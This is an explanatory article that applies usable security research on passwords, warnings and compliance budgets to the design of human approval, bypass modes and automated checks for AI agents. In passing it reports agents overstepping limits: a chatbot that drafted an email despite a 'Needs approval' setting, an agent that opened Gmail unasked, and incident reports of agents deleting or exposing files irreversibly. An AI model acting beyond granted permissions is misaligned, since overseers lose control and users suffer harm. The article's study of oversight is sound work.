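# What usable security research teaches about designing human oversight of AI agents

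## Usable security and the ways people oversee AI agents

Usable security is the part of computer security research that studies how people deal with protective measures, such as whether they notice a warning, understand a permission request, follow a password rule or find a way around it. The field began in the late 1990s with work on passwords and encrypted email, and later expanded to browser warnings and phone app permissions. Some of its researchers now study AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools, for example by running commands, sending email or buying things. Companies that sell agents usually expect a person to approve, watch or review what the agent does. This overseer is in much the same position as somebody facing a browser warning. In both cases, a program is about to do something that may be dangerous, and the person was busy with something else.

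### The email encryption test of 1999

*Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999) did much to shape the field with an experiment on PGP 5.0, a program for encrypting and signing email. Whitten and Tygar chose PGP because its interface looked good by consumer software standards, so nobody could blame a failure on clumsy menus. They recruited twelve experienced email users, none of whom could describe the difference between public and private key cryptography. Each participant played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes, with the manuals available, to send the candidate's itinerary to five colleagues, signed and encrypted. To do this correctly, participants had to encrypt the message with each recipient's public key, which anyone may have, so that the recipient could open it with a private key that nobody else holds. An experimenter played the colleagues by email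 and told participants when a message had arrived unreadable or unprotected.

Four of the twelve participants completed the task. Seven at first encrypted the message with only their own public key, so their colleagues couldn't open it, and only two of those seven corrected the mistake in time. Three participants sent the secret unencrypted. Two noticed immediately, but the third seems to have believed that the program was encrypting his mail automatically.

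Whitten and Tygar tested only twelve people, too few to give a good estimate of how often the general public would fail. But they were looking for gross faults, and most participants failed even with hints sent by email.

Whitten and Tygar define security software as usable if the people expected to use it reliably learn which security tasks they have to perform, can work out how to perform them, avoid dangerous errors, and are comfortable enough with the interface to keep using it. An approval dialog can meet the first three conditions and fail the fourth if the overseer gets tired of it and switches it off. Whitten and Tygar also gave reasons why security is harder to design for than other software, and most of them apply closely to agents. Security is a secondary goal, since people use computers to get something else done. Security policies are abstract rules, which few people other than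 programmers find natural. Good feedback is hard to give because only the user knows what they wanted. Some mistakes can't be undone, because once a secret has been exposed, even briefly, nobody can be sure that no attacker has read it. An overseer faces the same problem when an agent emails a customer list to the wrong address.

### One coding task, and where a person can step in

Suppose a developer asks an agent to reorganise the login module of a web application. The agent reads the relevant files, edits several of them, runs the tests, finds that a library is missing, installs it from the internet, runs the tests again and offers to send the result to the team's shared repository. Each step is a tool call, an action that the agent requests from a piece of software. The language model only produces text. A surrounding program turns some of that text into a command and runs it, so a check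 can go between the request and its execution. If the agent also deletes a table of user accounts that it considers obsolete, that is overreach, an action beyond the task the user gave it.

People can intervene at other times besides just before an agent acts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and sorted the developers' oversight work into four forms.

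The earliest form of oversight, called a priori control, consists of the limits a developer sets before handing over a task. In the login example, these might be a file of standing instructions about the project or a list of things the agent may never delete. Some participants spent a lot of time on configuration, while one admitted to running the default mode without changing the settings. Next comes co-planning, in which the developer and agent draft a plan together and break the job into pieces small enough to test separately. They might agree at this stage not to change the table of user accounts. Real-time monitoring means following the agent's logs or written reasoning as it works, and pausing or stopping it when something looks wrong. Post hoc review means reading the changes and testing them once the agent has finished.

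Participants rarely monitored the agent while it worked. Most never looked at its reasoning unprompted, and those who did only glanced at it. Correcting an agent partway through a task also worked badly; one developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again. Dhanorkar and her colleagues suspect that people skipped monitoring because they had already split their tasks into small pieces that finished quickly. If so, skipping it becomes riskier as people hand over longer tasks.

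Participants discussed reviewing the agent's work afterwards more than any other form of oversight. Developers understood code less well when they had not written it, and after every correction they felt they had to reread all of it in case the agent had changed something elsewhere. One participant read and approved every line of serious production code, while another let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Several assumed that the agent had done what its plan described, which is not a safe assumption.

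The sample was skewed, since 12 of the 17 participants worked at the same large company as the researchers and all of them used agents regularly. People with less experience would presumably find each form of oversight harder. Dhanorkar and colleagues also acknowledge that their interview questions partly shaped the division into before, during and after, but the division is still useful.

### Prompts, rules, limits and checks

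A permission prompt stops the agent until the overseer allows or refuses an action. In effect, it makes an overseer who was not watching monitor the agent live for a moment. Most products also have other mechanisms that settle some requests so the overseer doesn't have to answer them.

A standing rule is a decision made in advance (allow, ask or never) that covers a class of actions, such as "always allow the test suite" or "never send anything to the shared repository". A scope limit restricts what the agent can reach, for example to one folder, a few websites or an isolated virtual machine. An automated check is a model or program that allows an agent's action, blocks it or passes it on for review, without asking a person first. In bypass mode, the agent acts without permission prompts.

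Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks each action in a fixed order, according to Anthropic's documentation. It first looks for a rule that forbids the action, and such a rule blocks the call even in bypass mode. It then applies the session's permission mode, followed by any rule that allows the action. If none of these settles the matter, the program passes the question on. Anthropic's newer documentation also lists a few actions that no mode approves automatically, including bypass mode.

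*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviews the documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports of 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Sixteen had scope settings, 15 asked for approval at run time and 14 accepted written policies. A system counts if it offers at least one mechanism of that kind, and the figures do not measure how many people use it or how well it works. The written policies vary especially widely. Some are rules that a separate program enforces. Others, such as the instruction files that Claude Code and Cursor read at the start of a session, are plain-language text that the agent itself has to interpret. Wang and colleagues compare relying on such text to asking the agent to promise to behave.

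The products also have different defaults. Aider, a coding agent that runs in the terminal, has no sandbox (an isolated area to work in). OpenAI's Codex starts with network access turned off. Claude Code and Cursor fall between the two, allowing common actions and asking the user about dangerous ones. Several systems let the user make an approval last by clicking "always allow", and GitHub's Copilot CLI and Cursor have a mode that skips all approvals.

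A hands-on comparison of five commercial agents, *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), counts against Wang and colleagues' conclusion that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to judge whether an action is safe. That conclusion was already doubtful when they wrote it, shortly before the comparison. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner set up each agent in a clean environment, granted it a few permissions, and gave it tasks such as drafting and sending an email. They repeated the tasks under each available setting, then tried to revoke the permissions.

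| Agent | What the user could set | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (chatbot) | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Under "Needs approval" it sometimes went ahead without asking |
| Claude Cowork (desktop) | Approval when the agent requests access, for example to delete files in a folder | Old sessions kept their permissions, and the app offered no way to revoke them |
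| Codex (desktop) | Approval prompts, or an automated reviewer that is off by default | The reviewer applied to every tool in the session or to none |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | No approval in advance | Every action under a permission policy needed a fresh approval |
| ChatGPT, agent mode (remote browser) | Nothing | It opened Gmail without asking |

Michael and Roesner conclude from this that users must choose between frequent prompts and an automated check they can barely see or adjust. In the most awkward case, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected, and the browser's log marked the request as needing no approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. A draft is minor, but a user who has chosen "Needs approval" and sees no prompt will assume that nothing has happened,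 much as one of the PGP participants assumed that his mail was encrypted. Because these products are closed, the researchers could observe what the agents did but could not examine the code that decided it.

Defaults have changed since the spring of 2026, most visibly in Claude Code, which was not among the five. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an automated check on 24 March, Claude Code still asked by default about every file write and every shell command. Auto mode, in which models make the permission decisions, was a research preview that developers had to switch on, and Anthropic left it off by default in the desktop app. It became generally available to all users on 10 July. By late 2026 Anthropic had renamed the ask-every-time setting "Manual", though it still used the name `default` in configuration files. Anthropic described Manual as the starting mode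 for sessions in which nothing else selects one. Terminal sessions of this kind show a notice that auto mode is not the organisation's default, which implies that it is the default for other users and that asking a person every time has become one option among several.

Official guidance does not require human involvement at every step either. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override its output and stop it. Under Singapore's governance framework for agents, organisations should define checkpoints for human approval, covering high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and boundaries set by the user. By mid-2026, many safety researchers and developers thought that people should make decisions at a limited number of such checkpoints, chosen by how risky and reversible an action is, and that agents should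 be given more freedom based on their track record.

### Three suspected mistakes

Usable security has its own history of bad designs, and there is reason to suspect that agent oversight is repeating three of them.

- **Blaming the person.** An organisation treats a bad approval as the overseer's carelessness when the design made a careful decision unlikely, an error that Anne Adams and Angela Sasse identified in password policy in 1999.
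- **Asking too often.** Each extra request draws on the overseer's compliance budget, the limited effort a person will spend on security demands before starting to avoid them.
- **Giving advice that costs more than it saves.** An instruction such as "read every command before you approve it" can take up more of people's time than the harm it prevents would have cost them.

Habituation is a weakening response to something a person sees repeatedly, and it can set in without the person choosing it. When an overseer faces too many requests, the practical result is approval fatigue, in which the overseer approves them with less and less scrutiny.

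Checking whether a particular arrangement has these problems requires some measurements. If an overseer receives 1,000 requests in a week and five are harmful, the base rate, or the share of all requests that are harmful, is 0.5%. If she stops three of the five, her catch rate is 60%. If she also refuses 20 harmless requests, those are 20 false alarms, which are harmless actions that a person or a program flags or refuses. At six seconds a request, her oversight load is 1,000 decisions and 100 minutes a week. In real work, nobody knows which requests were harmful, so the catch rate can't be calculated directly. One way to estimate it is a seeded test, which places a harmless imitation of a dangerous request among the real ones and records whether the overseer stops it.

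### Where the comparison with browser warnings may fail

Much of the best evidence on how people respond to security requests comes from browser warnings, and writers on agents often apply it to their own subject, sometimes too readily. For example, Wang and colleagues state that users click through more than 90% of certificate warnings, but they cite a study of analysts who handle alarms in security operations centres. Even when the figures are sound, responding to a browser warning differs from overseeing an agent in ways that matter.

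How an overseer should judge an agent's request depends on what happened before it. A browser warning concerns one website, and most of what a person needs to know about it could in principle fit on the screen. A request to run a script is harmless if the overseer wrote the script, but may not be if the agent rewrote it ten steps earlier. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, draws a similar contrast with phone permissions. A phone app asks for access to a known resource such as the camera. A coding agent may ask to run a command it chose mid-task, and the developer has to judge both what the command will do and whether it is relevant to the task.

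The overseer has also delegated the task, which both helps and hinders oversight. Overseers know what they asked for, whereas few people browsing the web can judge a certificate, and Salerno and colleagues found that whether a request fits the task influences whether practitioners grant it. But refusing a request delays the overseer's own work, and someone who delegated a task to stop thinking about its details is poorly placed to think about them on demand. An agent's permissions can also allow actions the user never intended.

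Agents can also interrupt people much more often than browser warnings do. Wang and colleagues estimate that a single job, such as reorganising a login module, can trigger dozens of prompts when Claude Code asks about each action, though they offer this as an illustration and did not measure it. The findings on fading attention should therefore apply to agents at least as strongly as to browsers. The findings on wording are less safe to apply to agents, because even a well-written dialog about one command may leave out the steps that led to it.

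## Estimating how much effort overseers will give

Dozens of permission prompts in one job can do harm because overseers have limited patience for them. Usable security researchers have studied how much effort people will put into meeting security demands and what they do when they reach their limit. Most of this research looked at office staff struggling with passwords. Its methods can help find out how much a particular group of people will put up with, though its findings don't provide a number that applies directly to agent oversight.

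### The compliance budget

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two companies about why they did or did not follow security policy. The employees weighed the burdens and benefits they expected compliance to bring, both for themselves and for the company.

A set of slides that draws on the paper, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, breaks these considerations down. The burdens of complying include physical and mental effort, and failures, delays and restarts that interfere with the employee's main task. Employees weigh these against the risks of not complying, such as a reprimand for themselves or financial loss for the company, each discounted by how likely they think it is. According to the slides, the burden employees perceive matters more than the burden an observer could measure, and it accumulates from one task to the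 next.

A developer whose agent asks to install a library has to read the command and work out what it does. The agent sits idle until she answers, and afterwards she has to find her place again in her own work. If she refuses a library that the project needs, the job fails. Checking might stop a malicious package, but she is unlikely to encounter one on any given day, and it would hurt her employer at least as much as her.

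The effort employees put into measures that do not obviously help their work adds up until it reaches a limit, which Beautement and colleagues call the compliance threshold. *Authentication Diary Study* (Steves, Chisnell and colleagues, 2014) quotes their definition: "the point at which the individual no longer has the will to comply". Past this point, an employee may start to avoid even a sensible request that takes little effort, because of the effort already spent on earlier ones. The limit also varies. *Human factors*, a July 2009 column, reports Sasse's view that the same burden weighs differently on different people and at different times.

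Beautement and colleagues want managers to treat the compliance budget like a financial one. This usefully reminds them that effort used on one demand is not available for another, but nobody has found a fixed unit for this effort as there is for money. Steves and colleagues point out that users cannot put a figure on their own budget, although they do notice fatigue building up. Seventeen interviews also can't show where the threshold lies, how quickly people recover overnight, or whether one long demand tires them as much as ten short ones. Researchers have measured how many demands people face, how long the demands take, how often they go wrong and which workarounds people admit to, and the budget is a metaphor that connects these measurements.

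People may even keep no running total and judge each demand on its own merits. If effort does accumulate, abolishing a pointless monthly password change should make a developer slightly more careful with her agent's requests, but if she judges each request separately, it should make no difference. Interviews and diaries can't settle the question, so a team that wants to know would have to remove a burden and check whether developers review requests more carefully.

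### A day of logging in

The best detailed record of such demands comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Sasse, Steves and colleagues (2014), in *The Great Authentication Fatigue*, asked 23 NIST employees to record each time they had to prove their identity over 24 hours. Participants noted when each event began and ended, which device they were using, what went wrong and how frustrated they felt on a five-point scale. The researchers then interviewed 22 of them.

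Participants recorded 528 logins and similar events, an average of 23 each, with individual totals from 4 to 40. Problems occurred in 48 of these, and half of the problems were typing mistakes. The researchers also estimated how long a login takes by splitting it into keystrokes, clicks and mental steps, each with a standard time for a practised user. By this estimate, entering a username and a password that met the agency's rules takes 10 seconds, or about four with a password manager.

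Logging in 23 times a day takes less than four minutes at 10 seconds per login, yet participants had rearranged their work to avoid it. Some refused an agency laptop or handed theirs back because its encrypted disk required an extra login. Colleagues had to wait several days for answers while these people were travelling. Others stopped dealing with email from home, saved up tasks so that one login would cover several, or kept moving the mouse to stop the computer from locking after 15 minutes.

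The seconds spent typing clearly leave out most of the effort of authenticating. One participant described going to fetch a security token, getting into a conversation in the hallway, and returning with only a vague idea of the message they had wanted to send. A few preferred to spend several minutes looking for a piece of paper with a password on it rather than try to remember it. For them, minutes of searching took less effort than seconds of recall, so ranking the two options by time would have put them in the wrong order.

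Sasse and colleagues also cite research suggesting that switching tasks affects concentration for the next 20 to 30 minutes. The time lost per login must be less than that on average, since 23 logins at 20 minutes each would use up more than seven and a half hours. How much an interruption disrupts work depends on what it interrupts, and the diaries did not measure that directly.

Diaries have weaknesses of their own. The NIST participants were volunteers, mostly researchers with a background in computing, and they described a single day. Many left out logins outside work, which were optional, so the true average was probably higher. Several were surprised to have logged in less often than they expected, which suggests that people's impressions are a poor guide to the number of requests they face, though they may be a good guide to how annoying the requests are. An average is also of limited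 use to a designer because people differ. *A Study of Authentication in Daily Life*, which used a wearable digital diary, found that behaviour and opinions varied greatly between participants. Systems also wrongly rejected the participants in 3% to 12% of attempts, depending on the method.

### The finite-effort user

Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot (2014), in *Password Portfolios and the Finite-Effort User*, built limited effort into a mathematical model of passwords. Conventional advice calls for a strong and different password on every account. That would minimise losses from attacks if remembering passwords cost nothing, but the task becomes impossible as the number of accounts grows. Florêncio and colleagues therefore look for the plan that minimises a sum across all of a person's accounts:

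total cost = expected loss from attacks + effort of managing the passwords

When effort is taken into account, the best plan for somebody with many accounts includes some weak passwords and some reuse. A person who has fifty accounts and can remember five strong passwords does better to use those five for her bank, her main email address and a few other important accounts than to spread the same effort over all fifty.

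Herley had already argued in 2009 that people are often right to ignore security advice that takes more effort than it saves. Under the finite-effort model, several pieces of advice may also be too much together even if each is worth following. A rule that overseers must read every command before approving it doesn't account for this limit. An overseer who has 20 minutes for 200 prompts can give each one six seconds, whether the agent wants to list the files in a folder or delete the table of user accounts. She would do better to spend almost no time on the first request and several minutes on the second.

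The password model does not carry over completely. People usually know in advance which of their accounts matter most, such as their bank account. An overseer has to spend some effort on each request to find out whether it deserves more, unless the system has already sorted the requests by how much attention they need.

### Shadow security

People who run out of patience with official rules may still care about security. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed 118 interviews with employees of a large multinational company in the United States and Britain. All 118 knew the information they handled was important, and 108 said they actively protected it. Many still broke the rules, often replacing the official measure with one of their own. The paper calls these replacements shadow security because the security department usually cannot see them.

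Slow or awkward security measures prompted many of the workarounds. Forty-seven employees said following the rules slowed their work. One of them copied files to an unencrypted memory stick and deleted them afterwards, thinking this was a reasonable precaution, although an attacker can often recover deleted files. Thirty-seven wrote down passwords for systems they rarely used and then took some care to protect the note. Thirteen mentioned people borrowing a colleague's account because their own access took too long to arrive. One new team member waited about four months for access and got it when he was about to leave.

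Fifty-three employees said that other security measures had stopped them from doing their main task, and 43 had resorted to unofficial methods in response. The first trick one of them learned was to ask senders to change a file's extension so it would get past the company's filter. Another carried two laptops, a locked-down one for everyday work and one on which he could install software.

These counts are not reliable estimates of how common each workaround was. The employees volunteered through a company newsletter, and some probably didn't mention their workarounds, because the interviewers asked about their experience of security policies without encouraging them to admit breaking any. But the interviews are good evidence against the usual explanation, that people break security rules out of ignorance or indifference. Managers who believe this explanation respond with training or discipline,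 and both add to the load that caused the problem. Blaming the person in this way also hides useful information, because each workaround points to a security measure that doesn't fit the work.

The company was unlikely to learn this from complaints. Eight participants said that concerns they reported seemed to go unnoticed, and another 13 saw no attempt to improve anything. Employees got advice largely from their line managers, but the three managers among the participants had received no security training. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that security staff may take the absence of complaints as proof that a measure works, when employees have found a way around it.

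### The same avoidance with agents

Avoiding oversight is easier in agent software than in most office systems because agent software often has a setting for it. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on most non-enterprise plans would start with an automated check. It reported that 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode and that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, in addition to the many who had written broad rules allowing such commands.

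The 62% covers two different choices. A developer who clicks "don't ask again" for the command that runs her tests has made a sensible standing rule, while one who switches to bypass mode has turned off prompts for the whole session. The figure also includes people who made either choice only once. The 25% is more informative, but it counts sessions, not people, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. Some of those sessions may have run in an isolated environment where the agent could do little damage. Anthropic was also using the figures to argue for its automated check. Even so, if developers found the prompts worth answering, a company would not expect a quarter of sessions to start without them.

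Anthropic found that users who kept permission prompts approved 97% of them. Most requests are presumably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they still make an effort when a decision seems to be about their work.

When review fails, an agent can do lasting damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files across 13 products. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a flaw that had not yet hurt anyone. Among the harmful cases with a known outcome, 40% involved losses that nobody could fully reverse.

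User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of these and uninformative prompts in 31, so at least six involved both. The two problems may well reinforce each other, since an overseer has little reason to keep answering prompts if she learns nothing from them. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that asks to build a project containing a malicious dependency. The prompt shows an ordinary build command, but the build secretly reads the user's login keys. An overseer could not discover this from the prompt, even if she studied it for a full minute.

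The researchers found causes in the surrounding program in 218 reports and in the model in 168, and many reports had more than one kind of cause, so the 105 reports don't show that careless users are the main problem. People also post about disasters much more often than about uneventful sessions, so the collection can't be used to estimate how likely automatic approval is to end badly.

Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners when they scrutinize less. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. The researchers suspect the real share is higher, because respondents were describing their own behavior.

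The interviews suggest several reasons for quick approvals. One practitioner had stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent. A third, with three hours left to deliver some work, let the agent write it, checked that it ran and shipped it without reading it. People might approve quickly because they are habituated, because they trust the agent more over time, or because they have used up the effort they are willing to give, and the survey can't distinguish these causes. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn software makers against treating repeated approval as a sign of what the user wants.

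Scrutiny rose again when more was at stake. About three quarters of respondents took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. These respondents seem to ration their effort much as Florêncio and colleagues' model recommends, but they rely on quick impressions of risk that could be wrong.

Some overseers have also developed what amounts to shadow security for agents. They give blanket approval but keep credentials and certain commands off limits, ask another agent to check the first one's conclusions, or carry out deletions themselves. These habits may protect them well or badly, but an organisation that looks only at its approval records won't know the habits exist.

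### Estimating the budget of a real team

A team has to estimate an overseer's compliance budget from behaviour. It should begin by counting all the security interruptions its members already face, including those unrelated to agents. It can count permission prompts from software logs. For the other interruptions, a diary like the one at NIST, kept for a few ordinary days, is better than asking people to guess. The table shows an invented day for one developer, using Sasse and colleagues' estimate of 10 seconds per login.

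| Interruption | Times a day | Seconds each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging in or unlocking a computer | 20 | 10 | 3 min 20 s |
| Entering a code from a phone | 6 | 20 | 2 min |
| Security warnings and update notices | 5 | 6 | 30 s |
| Permission prompts from an agent | 60 | 6 | 6 min |
| All interruptions | 91 | | 11 min 50 s |

Adding the agent has roughly doubled the time this developer spends on security and tripled the number of interruptions. The prompts take only six minutes, but if she also needs a minute to resume work after one interruption in three, that adds about half an hour, far more than all the timed actions together. The team should therefore time how long people take to resume work, as well as the click itself, by watching a few of them or asking them soon after an interruption. Response times in the logs can overstate effort, since the developer may have been at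 lunch while a prompt waited 20 minutes.

Next, the team should look for workarounds. Some leave traces, such as sessions in bypass mode, "don't ask again" clicks, or approvals that arrive faster than anyone could read the request. Others come out only in conversation, and people won't describe them if they expect to get into trouble. The multinational's security chief promised employees that nobody would identify them or follow up on what they said, and the researchers reported only combined results. A team could offer similar protection by having someone outside the management line conduct the interviews. The most useful question is probably what people do when a prompt gets in the way, because they can answer it without admitting to anything.

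The team also has to ask what each request displaces. At NIST, requests often displaced work, such as an email nobody sent from home or an idea someone forgot by the next morning. With agents, they may displace another form of oversight. Developers in the study by Dhanorkar and her colleagues talked most about reviewing an agent's finished work. If 60 prompts a day leave a developer too tired to read the final changes properly, the prompts may reduce security even if she answers every one.

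These observations give a rough range. If developers who receive 20 prompts a day mostly read them and those who receive 60 have mostly switched to bypass mode, the team's limit probably lies between the two. The comparison is imperfect because people who use agents heavily may differ in experience or in the kind of work they do. A trial gives stronger evidence. The team can remove some prompts, or an unrelated burden such as frequent screen locks, and check a few weeks later whether people read the remaining requests more carefully and bypass them less. Kirlappos and colleagues recommend measuring the burden once a system is in use and continuing to measure it, because each new system adds to it. For example, an estimate made before the team started running three agents at once will be out of date.

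## Deciding which requests are worth their cost

Once a team has a rough idea of how much effort its overseers will give, it has to decide what to use that effort for. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) approached this decision for security advice by comparing the effort the advice takes with the harm it prevents. He concluded that people are often right to ignore such advice.

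Suppose a piece of advice lowers a person's yearly chance of falling victim to an attack by Δp, and the attack costs each victim H. By Herley's test, the advice is worth following only if

cost of following the advice < Δp × H

Herley thought security experts usually applied a much weaker test: whether the advice lowered the risk at all. Almost any advice passes, because the test leaves out the value of people's time. Herley valued that time at $14.50 an hour, twice the US minimum wage. At that rate, one hour from each of the 180 million American adults then online was worth $2.6 billion, and a minute a day from each came to $15.9 billion a year.

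Everybody spends time following security advice every day, but it benefits only the people who would otherwise have become victims. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours recovering, even advice that prevents the attack completely is worth following only if it takes each user less than a second a day.

### Passwords, phishing and certificate warnings

In 2009, websites commonly told people to choose long passwords with mixed characters, avoid dictionary words, never write a password down or share it, change it often and use a different one for every site. The average user had about 25 accounts and 6.5 passwords, so following the last rule would have nearly quadrupled the number of passwords to remember. That rule protected people mainly when an attacker stole a password from one site and also knew the victim's username at another. Long and complex passwords don't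 help when someone types them into a fake site or when malicious software records the keystrokes.

Herley used PayPal's fraud losses to put an upper limit on the benefit. They came to about 13 cents a year for each of its 70 million active users, or one minute's earnings at the minimum wage. This is his least reliable estimate. PayPal's security chief had put fraud at 0.41%, which Herley wrote as 0.49% and applied to the company's revenue. Payment companies usually quote fraud as a share of the money they handle, which is much larger than their revenue, so the real losses may have been many times higher.

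His figures for phishing, in which attackers lure people to a fake login page, are more convincing. The standard advice was to read the web address carefully. Attackers responded by swapping a letter for a similar-looking digit, or by putting a bank's real address at the start of a longer one they owned. Each trick required another rule, and the rules had exceptions because some real banks used addresses that didn't contain their name.

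Herley estimated American phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per online adult, which is less than three minutes' pay at the minimum wage. He also calculated that if 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year and each spent 10 hours sorting it out, the average time lost across all users would be 2.2 minutes a year. Checking web addresses for a minute a day would take each user 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long.

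Certificate warnings did worst. A certificate is a digital document that lets a browser confirm which site it has reached, and the browser shows a warning if the certificate has expired, names a different site or was issued by the site itself. Herley found no evidence that such a warning had ever saved anyone from harm. Phishing sites almost never used certificates, and the few that did had valid ones, so nearly every warning was a false alarm caused by a legitimate site's faulty setup. His evidence has a gap, though, because people who turn back at a warning rarely find out what would have happened if they had continued.

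### Harm to others, rare losses and attackers who adapt

People who consider only the effects on themselves leave out the harm to others. A hijacked computer can send spam to strangers, and an employee's stolen password can expose a whole company. Herley's phishing total includes some of this harm, because it counts losses that banks refunded, but it omits indirect harm. His spam example suggests that indirect harm can be large. One campaign brought in $2,731 in sales and, on his assumptions, could have wasted about $28,000 worth of recipients' time. An agent's overseer may bear little of the harm from a bad approval, so a team should count the losses to her employer and its customers as well as her own.

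Security experts also point to rare but severe losses, such as an emptied bank account. Herley replied that the worst case is 1/p times as bad as the average, where p is the share of users who become victims. For phishing, the worst case is about 270 times as bad, but he thought users were right to respond to the average. This is a good reply when losses are modest and a bank refunds them, but not when a single loss could ruin the victim. Herley conceded that it might be impossible to design worthwhile advice against very rare attacks.

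Attackers also respond to what people do, so losses might rise if everyone stopped taking precautions. Herley answered this well for passwords by pointing out that most users already ignored the rules on strength and reuse "without apparent ill effect", so the measured losses already reflected widespread disobedience. His case is weaker for certificates because, by his own account, attackers avoided using them so as not to trigger a warning. The warnings may therefore have been deterring more convincing fake sites, a benefit that a count of people saved would miss. He accepted that browsers still needed certificates.

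Herley wanted security professionals to measure how often attacks succeed, withdraw outdated advice and rank the rest by importance, and they eventually did much of this for passwords. He did not want people to stop following security policies.

### How password policy changed

Organisations have made people change their passwords regularly since at least the 1980s, on the theory that a new password locks out anyone who has stolen the old one. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested that theory at the University of North Carolina, where people had to choose a new password every three months. They obtained scrambled passwords from more than 10,000 closed accounts and cracked as many as they could. For 7,752 of the accounts, they recovered at least one password that the user had later replaced.

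They then wrote a program that guessed the later password by making small changes to the earlier one, such as raising a digit by one, doubling an exclamation mark or moving the numbers to the front. They used some of the accounts to determine which changes the program should try first and tested it on the others. In 41% of accounts, the program found the later password in under three seconds on average. That speed requires an offline attack, in which the attacker has a stolen file and can make unlimited guesses. In 17% of accounts, the program needed fewer than five guesses on average, few enough to try on a live login page. The most successful single change was replacing a 1 with a 2.

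The sample left out accounts in which the researchers had cracked no passwords, so it probably excluded some of the most careful users. The program also failed to guess the new password in the other 59% of accounts. Expiry therefore did some good, but only against an attacker still using a stolen password weeks or months later, and every user had to change passwords four times a year. Zhang and colleagues suggested abolishing expiry, perhaps requiring much longer passwords instead.

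If strict rules brought so little benefit, why did some organisations impose them? For *Where Do Security Policies Come From?* (2010), Florêncio and Herley compared the password rules of 75 websites. They measured the weakest password each site would accept in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of possible passwords. The formula is

strength = minimum length × log₂(number of characters to choose from)

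The median minimum password strength was 19.9 bits for commercial sites, 31.0 for banks and brokerages, 43.7 for universities and 47.6 for government sites. A six-digit number has 19.9 bits (6 × log₂ 10). Sites were not stricter when they were larger, protected something more valuable or were attacked more often. PayPal, which phishers imitated more than any other site in the sample, accepted passwords of 26.6 bits.

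Competition for users was a better predictor of how strict a site's password rules were. The median required strength was 19.9 bits where people could easily go elsewhere and 41.5 bits where they couldn't. Florêncio and Herley concluded that a shop loses sales when customers can't log in, while a university or government office loses little and so has less reason to resist strict rules. They chose the sites by category, not at random, and acknowledged that public bodies may have copied official guidelines or one another. Copying could explain how strict rules spread, but it wouldn't show that the rules were necessary. A security department that requires approval for every agent action may also have little reason to resist strict rules if the developers' lost time never appears in its budget.

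The main security argument for complex passwords also weakened. Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot found in *An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research* that offline attacks, which strong passwords are supposed to resist, are possible in far fewer circumstances than people generally believe.

NIST's current guideline on logging in to US government systems, SP 800-63B-4, rejects both kinds of rule. The earlier edition advised against regular password changes, and the 2025 revision forbids them. Under NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a service must force a change only when there is evidence that someone has compromised the password, and it must not require a mixture of character types. NIST's *Strength of Passwords* explains that people respond to such requirements predictably. Someone who would have chosen "password" picks "Password1" if the rules require a capital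 letter and a number, and "Password1!" if they also require a symbol.

NIST still makes demands on users. A password that is the only protection for an account must have at least 15 characters, which is stricter than many older rules. But this takes effort mainly when someone chooses the password, whereas expiry rules made people choose a new one every few months. NIST also gives more of the work to software, which must reject common passwords, limit failed guesses and let people use password managers.

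NIST also withdrew a login method that closely resembles a permission prompt. A phone and a login screen each showed a code, and the person was supposed to check that the codes matched before pressing "approve". Some people approved without comparing them, so attackers sent repeated requests until somebody gave in to stop the annoyance. NIST now requires the person to transfer the code from one device to the other, so a careless click can no longer approve a login.

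Old advice can persist after an official reversal. In *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, a public comment to NIST, Hickford (2024) wrote that many security professionals he had worked with still thought NIST recommended expiry. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that a team should set a review date for each approval requirement it introduces, because people may otherwise keep enforcing it long after the reasons for it have gone.

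### A break-even rule for one request

With a few changes, Herley's test also works for a single permission prompt. The prompt is worth showing if

p × d × L > t × w + f × B

The left side is the harm that the prompt prevents on average, where p is the base rate, d is the catch rate and L is the average harm when a harmful request goes through. The right side is the cost of asking. The overseer takes time t to answer and earns a wage w. She also wrongly refuses a share f of requests, and each wrong refusal costs B, for example because a job fails or she has to reword the task.

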